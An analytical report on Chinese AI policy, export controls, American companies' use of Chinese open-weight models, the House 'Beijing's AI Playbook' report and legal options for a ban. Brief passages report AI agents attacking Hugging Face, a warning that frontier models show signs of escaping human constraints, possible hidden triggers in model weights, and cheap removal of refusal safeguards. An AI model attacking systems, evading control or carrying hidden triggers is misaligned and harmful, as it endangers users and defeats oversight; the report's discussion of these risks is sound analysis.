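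Beijing published a milder proposal on October 16. It would add 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (MOFCOM and MOST, 2025, Georgetown translation) bans the export of prohibited technologies and requires official approval to export restricted ones. The October draft covers 40 technologies in AI, solar power and biomedicine. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted.

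Under the draft, a Chinese company would need approval to install a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. It could still serve foreign customers through websites, apps and APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Most AI technology would stay freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and the rules would not cover technology that developers had already made public. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as using AI to write and modify malicious software.

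The draft's distinction between services and transfers fits particularly well with the view that Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese AI. A foreign company that downloads an open model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, but one that uses a model on a Chinese company's servers can lose access overnight. If Beijing mainly wanted to stop rivals from learning from its best models, it would also have restricted APIs, since rivals can use them for distillation. The draft encourages exporting AI as a service, which gives China the most influence while transferring the least technology.

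That may not have been its purpose. Services also earn more money than free downloads, so a trade ministry would want to protect them anyway. The catalogue's history is another reason for caution. Beijing added several battery technologies to it in July 2025, and the Georgetown translators took this as a sign that China believed it led the world in them. Officials now seem to treat AI like batteries and solar panels, as a valuable industry whose methods should stay in China.

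Beijing has applied the rules lightly so far. Companies had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. Six days later, on October 22, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had finished registering models for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Six days is a short time for a serious security review. Beijing may have wanted to reassure foreign customers, or it may be building a system that it intends to enforce more strictly later.

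### Open-weight releases

Open releases are some evidence that Beijing is not racing to superintelligence, since a government trying to get there first would be unlikely to let its laboratories publish their best work. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons.

The laboratories choose to release their models openly, and Beijing merely allows it. Openness also costs them less than it appears to. According to Liang's explanation to investors, summarised in *7300字干货版* (Li and Wen, 2026), DeepSeek prices its API so that a new batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months. Other companies can download the same model, but their costs are higher, so they cannot make money by hosting it at DeepSeek's price. Openness would lose DeepSeek business, he said, only if it tried to charge far more. He also said that DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start, whereas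 Z.ai's open releases felt forced.

Beijing's tolerance of open models is still informative, because officials have had good reasons to end it. By October 2026, they knew that Chinese models were approaching the abilities that had alarmed them in Mythos, and they had a legal instrument ready. They chose instead to simplify licences for open-source exports. This choice is easy to explain under the productivity reading, since open models let thousands of Chinese companies adapt AI without paying a developer. Under the dependence reading it is a compromise, because free downloads bring foreign users but little control over them.

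Foreign users also bring diplomatic benefits. Xi announced measures in July to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). American critics may see this as an attempt to create dependence, and contracts that tie a country to Chinese clouds and chips would support that reading. But a country that trains its own engineers and runs a downloaded model becomes less dependent on other countries, including China, so the details of the help matter more than the announcement.

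### What the armed forces buy

China's army would want AI under all three readings, so its buying AI does little to show which is right. Chan himself told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. What they buy is more useful evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a Georgetown study, examined 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies had published in 2020. It found purchases for specific uses, such as autonomous vehicles, surveillance analysis and predicting when equipment would need repair.

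The DeepSeek purchases that Anthropic cites continue this pattern with better software and show that the armed forces want to use AI to fight more effectively. An official deciding whether to license chips can reasonably treat that as a serious risk without believing that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Published contracts are a biased sample, though, because they would omit the most sensitive programmes. Secretly training a military frontier model would require a very large cluster, which would be hard to hide, but a smaller project that adapted a civilian model could easily escape notice.

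The army's needs also differ from those of the laboratories. Commanders want systems that work without an internet connection, behave predictably and reveal nothing to an enemy. An open-weight model can run offline, but the Pentagon can get an exact copy and study it for weaknesses. As models become more important in war, Chinese commanders have a growing reason to want the best ones kept secret. Laboratories that depend on openness to attract talent and customers have reason to resist.

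Chinese officials also worry about relying on such systems. In November 2026, the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI in command systems leaves less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Beijing gives up nothing by publishing such a warning, and the armed forces are still buying these systems.

### What the plans call for

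China's official plans matter because ministries and local governments write budgets to match them and officials' careers can depend on the results. The founding document is the State Council's 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal resembles the one Gabbard described to the Senate. But a country can lead the AI industry without building superintelligence, and most of the plan concerned research, industry, public services and defence.

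The State Council issued its AI Plus policy in August 2025. The "plus" stands for the fields to which officials want to add AI, such as manufacturing, scientific research, consumption and public services. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. This target is narrower than the goal described in *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which is to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Like surveys of adoption, the target may count casual use.

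The current five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a full chapter on computing power. VandeHei connects the emphasis on using AI with China's domestic problems. The population has shrunk for four years and is ageing fast, which makes robots attractive. But youth unemployment is 19 per cent, which makes it dangerous to replace workers quickly, so Beijing has reason both to encourage adoption and to control its pace.

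Party writers have explained the policy in similar terms. In a June 2026 essay in a journal that Qiushi publishes, Yang Jianlei called AI a new kind of production tool and said people do not really want another "mind" independent of humans. He wanted China to develop AI under its own control and to abandon what he saw as the Western habit of simply piling up chips and electricity. He also admitted China still relied on other countries for advanced training chips, which may partly explain his preference for efficiency.

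The plans strongly support the productivity and self-reliance readings. They are weaker evidence against the superintelligence reading, because a government that had decided to race might not announce it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, also said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. An analyst who relies on the English translation alone can easily read the statement as evidence of a race.

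### What laboratory founders want

The leaders of several Chinese laboratories do say they want AGI, and Liang is the clearest example. A transcript of his May meeting with investors leaked in July, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed to Li and Wen that it was genuine. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek worked only on the "main line" towards AGI. He regarded consumer and business products as by-products and ruled out video generation because he thought it had little to do with intelligence.

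His roadmap runs from models that reason step by step to agents, then to models that keep learning after release. Ifeng Tech reported him as saying that such a model could develop its own next version. After that he expects a "singularity", a point at which progress becomes self-sustaining, and then AI in robots. Apart from putting robots last, his roadmap is close to what American laboratories describe.

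Talk of AGI can raise a company's value, so a founder's words to investors should be discounted somewhat. But Liang also took the risk of telling prospective investors that DeepSeek would not hurry to make money and was far from fully commercializing. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, also stresses his restraint about short-term gains. This restraint makes his commitment to AGI more credible than a press release would.

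Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal and that other laboratories discuss recursive self-improvement on calls with investors. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take these ideas more seriously than most people believe. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The post adds that Chinese companies may now believe in AGI without believing in superintelligence far beyond it.

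The aims of DeepSeek's founder, Liang, clearly differ from the state's. Beijing wants AI in almost every workplace by 2030, while Liang considers today's product markets tiny compared with what he expects later. He promises to publish his strongest model, but legal experts at a May 2026 roundtable proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models inside the country or barring their public release, according to a summary in an official journal of China's top court. Beijing would also like developers to use Huawei's chips, though Liang told investors that Huawei's production capacity was the problem.

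These aims can coexist for now. DeepSeek's free models help other companies spread the use of AI, which is work Liang prefers to avoid, and officials have let him release them. If he came close to a model that could develop its own successor, Beijing would have to decide whether to leave it with him, publish it or take control of it. Existing laws would let Beijing take control, so American officials cannot assume that a private Chinese laboratory will stay independent.

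### Two claims about AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the view that Beijing wants superintelligence to prominence in Washington. Its first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the same week in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024). He found that the almost 800-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. It gave no evidence for Helberg's claim about China. Lovely's objection was a good one. The commission had shown that China wanted to lead in AI and was investing heavily, but those facts are about equally likely under all three readings, so they could not justify a claim about AGI in particular.

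Lovely showed that the commission had not supported the claim, though he did not show that the claim was false. Some evidence that has emerged since, especially Liang's roadmap, would have supported it better than anything the commission offered. But that evidence concerns a company, and the commission was advising Congress to respond to a national effort.

Chan claimed the opposite in April 2026, when he told the House select committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He cited as evidence the 2017 plan, AI Plus, the focus on robots and efficiency, and the pattern of investment. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI.

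This is much better evidence than the commission had, and it covers actual programmes. It shows that Beijing's main AI policies are not designed to achieve AGI, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than the one Chan stated. It doesn't show that Chinese leaders have considered and rejected AGI, or that they would keep the same priorities if they had enough chips to compete at the frontier. If shortages of compute and capital explain part of the policy, as Chan believes, a large supply of American chips might change it. That slightly strengthens the case for controls, even for an official who accepts Chan's description of China today.

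### Whether Chinese leaders have changed their minds

Since Chan testified, Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI in terms closer to those American labs use. Opening a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi asked how humans could get along with "thinking machines", according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). In September the foreign ministry said it attached importance to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", as CNA reports in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry's statement was a diplomatic courtesy and is not evidence that Chinese policy has changed.

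Other signs that month pointed to older concerns. Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned instead about AI's use in "cognitive warfare" and its threat to political and ideological security. VandeHei concluded from this that the leadership fears AI turning against the regime and doesn't worry much about AI escaping human control.

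In mid-November, Qiushi warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It repeated the warning on its website on November 27 and added that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own view. The warning did not call for slowing AI development.

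The warning suggests that at least some people close to the leadership now take runaway AI seriously, but it doesn't show what they want to do about it. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion might try to cause one first, or might want an agreement to prevent one. The article also appeared the week Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when Beijing had reason to look responsible about AI.

Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under China's industry ministry, took a middle position in the party newspaper Guangming Daily on November 5. He argued that society needs AGI, but only a kind that people can observe, trace and restrain. He rejected building it first and adding safeguards later. His article suggests that AGI has become an acceptable goal to discuss in the official press, provided that people can control it, though one researcher's essay is weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

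In September, Thompson found weakening confidence in the old view that China was not pursuing AGI. Sheehan nevertheless told him that China's political leaders had not been drawn to the idea that AI development leads to AGI. Both judgements are reasonable if the leadership values frontier models more than it did in April but still has not organised its policy around them. The state's investment in DeepSeek and the export limits on models are consistent with this, but both are small compared with Beijing's refusal of chips and the sums it is spending to replace them.

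If Beijing changed its priorities, its allocation of chips would probably show the change before its speeches did. If it let its leading laboratories buy every H200 that Washington would license, or directed a large share of Huawei's output to one of them, it would become much more likely that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence. An end to open releases of the best models would be weaker evidence, since fear of cyberattacks could also explain it.

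## Companies that build on Chinese models

American companies that adopt Chinese AI assess it on a much smaller scale than Washington does. An engineer choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot needs to know how well it answers customers, what it costs to run and what could go wrong. In 2026 two House committees examined three companies that had chosen Chinese models, but the committees were more interested in what Beijing could do if much of the American economy ran on such models.

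### Three ways to get a model

A company can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on machines it owns or rents, or use an API to send requests to the same model on the Chinese developer's servers. It can also pay an American developer for a closed model, which usually costs more. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 per cent as much.

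| Risk | Chinese model on the company's machines | Same model through a Chinese service | Closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving | Low if the company controls its network | High, since Chinese law can reach the servers | Data goes to an American supplier |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and hard to find | Possible, and the developer can change the model | Possible, and customers can't inspect the weights |
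| Weak safeguards | The company must add its own | The developer may add some | Usually stronger |
| Censorship | Partly trained into the model | Trained in, and the service may filter answers too | No Chinese rules apply |
| Future terms | The company keeps its copy but may lose later versions | Price and access can change at any time | Price and access can change at any time |
| Legal exposure | Procurement bans, possible disclosure rules | The same, plus rules on sending data abroad | Washington may restrict foreign users |

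The risk to data depends mostly on where the model runs. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that requests sent through an API can pass to outside systems and, in large numbers, reveal business secrets, security arrangements and customer data. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services and the police. The committees accepted in their final report that running the model on American servers avoids most of this danger, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

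Hidden behaviour is part of a model's weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model was more likely to write insecure code when prompts contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. Testers can easily miss a flaw like this because they have to guess what triggers it. They can't look for the cause in the training data either. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

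Weak safeguards are a serious defect in a public chatbot, which strangers can talk to, but a minor one in a program that sorts invoices. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to reflect "socialist core values". The resulting censorship could distort a news summary but would rarely affect an answer about a refund.

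Ordinary record-keeping can reduce some of these risks. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record the source, version, licence and location of every model they use, including modified ones. It also advises them to check the software that loads a model, because a malicious configuration file can make that software run an attacker's code.

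Closed American models also carry a political risk. The Commerce Department banned Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 and then reversed the ban, but Lawfare argues that the episode damaged trust in American suppliers around the world. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own systems. Multinationals have to consider that Washington, as well as Beijing, may cut off a service.

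### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) lists other early adopters, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who moved his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2 because he found it performed much better.

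Airbnb told Congress that it runs customised versions of Qwen on American infrastructure. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Together they handle about 120 million tasks a year. If Qwen saved one cent on each, Airbnb would save $1.2 million a year, so even a small price difference gives the company a reason to switch models.

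The committees had asked Airbnb whether it tested the weights for security before using them, and whether anyone had checked them for backdoors. If no one had, they wanted to know whether its staff had discussed skipping the check. Airbnb replied that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid one. This reply and the American hosting are a good answer to worries about data and commercial pressure, but they don't rule out hidden behaviour in the model.

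The committees presented little evidence about Qwen. The three sets of security tests in their letter, by CAISI, Cisco and CrowdStrike, all concerned DeepSeek. The committees argued that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same censorship rules apply to Alibaba. Shared rules are a good reason to test Qwen, but they can't show how it would score. TechRepublic similarly notes that CAISI's figures apply only to the versions of DeepSeek that CAISI tested.

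In March 2026, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 and claimed that the model performed about as well as the leading American ones but cost far less. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that Anysphere later acknowledged it had started from Kimi, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. It did so only after an independent developer had identified the underlying model.

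Anysphere's customers couldn't weigh the risks for themselves because they didn't know the product contained a Chinese model. Insecure code is also most dangerous in a coding product like this, since programmers put Composer 2's output straight into their own software. CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek doesn't show that Kimi has the same flaw, and if it does, Anysphere's further training might have removed it. Only a test of Composer 2 itself could show whether it has the flaw.

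The committees added DoorDash in July. The delivery company said its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families. It defined this as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs per family, so the total could be as little as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

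Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. None of the companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

### The House joint report

The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee, released *Beijing's AI Playbook* on November 20, 2026. Over seven months, investigators had collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies and been briefed by them. They also held classified briefings and private roundtables and consulted frontier AI developers, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Some of those developers probably compete with the Chinese models under investigation. The report calls the three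 companies illustrative, so their experience can't show how common the use of Chinese models is.

The first of the report's five findings is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same model many times a day, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and run it millions of times. Sales figures are also a poor measure, since two of the three companies paid Chinese developers nothing. Modified copies make use even harder to track. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

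The second finding is that companies choose these models for their low cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The three companies' conduct fits this finding well.

The third finding is that much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models, and that American companies help by selling training data to Chinese labs. The report cites, as unconfirmed, a Forbes estimate that these sales bring in about $500 million a year. The fourth finding, about Beijing's strategy, is the most open to dispute.

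The fifth is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable. The report says it cost an estimated $4,400 to reduce the share of harmful requests refused by Zhipu's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

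These dangers are real, but American companies don't create them by using Chinese models. The Korean banks were harmed by someone else's use of a model. If Airbnb and DoorDash deleted every Chinese model tomorrow, criminals could still download the same weights and strip out the safeguards. The remedy is better defence, whatever model a company uses for customer service.

The chairmen also say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But their own comparison of Zhipu's model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview implies a gap of five months, only one month shorter.

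### The advisory on distillation

The report's third finding relies heavily on a September 8, 2026, joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it.

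According to the advisory, Chinese developers get around geographic limits on American models through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. They also spread their requests over many suppliers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

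The agencies say that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 partly to improve its models' customer-service dialogue. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Its assistant was already running by then, so the first version may not have benefited from the distillation, but later versions might.

The advisory is the US government's most detailed public accusation, but it contains at least one error. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The mistake doesn't refute the broader charge, but it is a reason to see the underlying records before relying on the details.

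The agencies mainly recommend that American AI developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. These recommendations offer little guidance to a company that has already downloaded Qwen. Its legal position is also unclear, because the agencies accuse Chinese developers of breaking American suppliers' terms of use, and companies that use the developers' models, such as Airbnb in its customer service, took no part in the alleged violations.

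### What the chairmen infer about Beijing

The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation. In their fourth finding, the chairmen go much further, describing open-weight distribution as a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on China and saying that the "monetization phase" has begun. When it announced the report, the House Select Committee on China accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models (*Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

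Some evidence supports part of this. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", so Beijing clearly wants foreign users. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which is close to the strategy the chairmen allege. But researchers often recommend policies their government doesn't adopt.

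The commercial evidence is weaker. Chinese developers are making heavy losses with help from state funds, and some new licences require large users to negotiate separate terms. But start-ups in many countries sell below cost to win customers and raise prices later, so Chinese developers would probably act this way even without a plan in Beijing. Airbnb and DoorDash also had not paid anything yet.

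The committees also found that a Chinese military cyber training facility had asked for DeepSeek in a July tender, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. They noted that major American companies use some of the same model families. The tenders are evidence that the army finds the models useful, but they are no more evidence of what a copy on an American server will do than the army's use of a common operating system would be.

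The companies' answers also don't show much dependence. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions. Beijing could withhold those later versions, which would hurt companies more each month as their old models became outdated. The third finding implies a limit to this threat. If Chinese progress does depend on distillation, American developers could make Chinese models less attractive by stopping it, which would give companies a reason to switch.

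The chairmen's main historical argument is the case of Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned against their network equipment, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The precedent shows that a warning alone won't stop companies from buying when the price is low. It is a less reliable guide to the cost of removing Chinese models, since workers had to take Huawei's equipment off towers, while DoorDash's hardest replacement would take its engineers up to six months. The chairmen reply that models are harder to find than radios because developers can rename them and put them inside other products, and Composer 2 is a good example of this.

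Their twelve recommendations are more moderate than their account of Beijing. They include an American initiative to build open-weight models, regular government tests of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The proposed bans cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the federal ban. Airbnb could keep using Qwen under these bans, but a defence contractor whose programmers use Cursor might have to stop using Composer 2.

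### The companies' defence

The chairmen set out much of the companies' case in their July letter to DoorDash, accepting that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few closed suppliers. The two committees published different versions of the letter's next sentence. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) says federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) says it should "reduce" that reliance by strengthening the alternatives.

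Companies also defend their use of Chinese open-weight models on the grounds of control, which a cheaper American service wouldn't give them. A company with the weights can train the model on its own data, keep that data in-house and decide when to upgrade. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to investigate, according to the Atlantic Council. This let it analyse the break-in without sending the evidence to another AI company.

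Much of the AI industry opposes restrictions on Chinese models. When the administration considered banning them, 179 AI companies signed a letter against it, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Many start-ups signed out of self-interest because they build on these models. The support of OpenAI and Google is more significant, because a ban would have removed some of their cheapest competitors.

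An American open model of similar quality would remove much of the disagreement. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, but the committees' ranking suggests that American developers were still far behind. Another article in Just Security warns against shutting down American open-weight development for safety reasons, because universities, start-ups and foreign governments that can't afford closed models would then build on Chinese ones.

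Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. The three cases only partly support him. Airbnb kept its data in the United States, and DoorDash knew how long each replacement would take. Anysphere did not name its base model at launch, which is better evidence for his view.

### Whether Washington can ban published weights

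The administration revived the idea of banning Chinese models in July 2026, days after the release of Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware judged in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. Mozilla reported that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that officials were instead relying on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American models.

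Existing legal tools are poorly suited to restricting the use of Chinese models. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, but the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a model sends the company nothing. Officials also considered declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions with foreigners. The law is awkward to use against companies that have signed no contract and paid no money. It also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok block President Trump's first attempt to ban the app in 2020.

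A ban would also raise a free speech question. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition, until a federal court ruled that source code is protected speech and officials backed down. The blogger polispandit (2026), in *Banning What Beats Us*, calls this the closest precedent for published weights. The comparison is imperfect, because people write source code partly for other people to read, while weights are billions of numbers that training produces.

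Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. But they think restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Chinese developers abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. The Supreme Court upheld that right in 1965 in a case about communist propaganda sent by mail.

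Washington's best recent precedent for restricting Chinese AI is the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, mainly because of the personal data TikTok collected. That reasoning could support a ban on Chinese AI services that receive Americans' data. It would be much harder to apply to Airbnb's copy of Qwen, which runs in the United States.

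Any ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative on a server in Europe. A ban on every derivative would reach American products such as Composer 2, but a company could avoid a ban on only the original weights with a little extra training. Rules on what federal agencies and contractors may use are easier to defend in court, because the government is choosing its own suppliers.

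### What a company asks and what a legislator asks

The companies and the committees could agree on every fact about Qwen and still disagree about whether Airbnb should use it, because a risk that one company can accept may be too large for a country. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If they use unrelated models, an average of one company a year will have a failure, and the chance that all 100 have one together is practically zero. If they all use derivatives of one model and a hidden flaw would disable every copy, the average is still one failure a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail at once.

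Each company faces the same 1 per cent either way, so it has no reason to pay more for a different model. Only someone responsible for the whole economy has reason to care how many others made the same choice. This is the best argument for the committees' involvement, and it doesn't depend on proof that Beijing has a plan.

The argument applies to American models too, since 100 companies that rely on one closed supplier can also fail together. Chinese models are different because a rival government could learn of a flaw, or order one to be planted, and choose when to use it. The committees would need evidence that someone can plant such a flaw in published weights, that it would survive a company's own training of the model, and that an attacker could trigger it on a server in the United States. CrowdStrike's finding about insecure code is relevant to part of this, but the insecure code seems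 more likely to be a side effect of censorship than a weapon.

Legislators also need to know which Chinese models companies rely on for essential work and how quickly they could replace them. An AI bill of materials would help identify the models and would let Cursor's customers decide for themselves. Congress could ask hospitals, banks and power companies to estimate how quickly they could switch, as DoorDash has done.

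In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a cruder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They wanted to discourage such use without a formal restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. If a disclosure named only the model, Airbnb's guests would learn that it came from Alibaba, but not whether their messages went to a server in China or the United States.

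## Companies that sell, invest and operate in China

A company that sells chips, cars or phones in China has to guess what both Washington and Beijing will allow, whereas an American company that downloads a Chinese model has to guess only what Washington will allow. The seller loses the sale if either government refuses. Suppose it thinks each government is 70 per cent likely to approve. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that both approve is 49 per cent. That chance could fall to 40 per cent if Beijing tends to refuse what Washington permits, and it rises to 70 per cent if the two governments always agree. Chip suppliers have recently been closer to the worst case, because Beijing restricted both the H20 and the H200 after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell them.

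### How Nvidia forecasts China

This uncertainty first cost Nvidia heavily in April 2025, when Washington began to require export licences for its H20 chips. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplier orders it no longer needed. Sales under licences granted that August brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's annual report.

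Nvidia's write-down for the H200 was much smaller, at $0.4 billion in the six months to July 2026, when Chinese restrictions reduced demand. Washington had licensed only small amounts, and the H200, unlike the H20, also has buyers outside China. If a chip costs $1 to make, sells for $2 in China and has no other buyers, it is worth making only if the chance of both approvals is above 50 per cent. If Nvidia could sell it elsewhere for 80 cents, a 17 per cent chance would be enough.

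In February 2026 Nvidia forecast its next quarter's revenue on the assumption that it would sell no data-centre processors in China. It made the same assumption in every quarterly forecast for the rest of the year.

| Forecast made in | Revenue forecast | China sales assumed | Licensed sales to China that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $78 billion | None | None |
| May 2026 | $91 billion | None | Less than 1% of data-centre revenue |
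| August 2026 | $108 billion | None | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026 | $130 billion | None | Nvidia had already stopped shipping |

Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter, $7.8 billion more than the forecast. China supplied $2.4 billion (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), almost a third of the difference.

Nvidia's assumption of zero sales in China is a cautious planning figure and doesn't mean the company thinks sales are impossible. If Beijing refuses the chips, Nvidia won't have to lower its forecast to investors. The inventory Nvidia builds for China is better evidence of what it expects, because it loses money on chips it can't sell.

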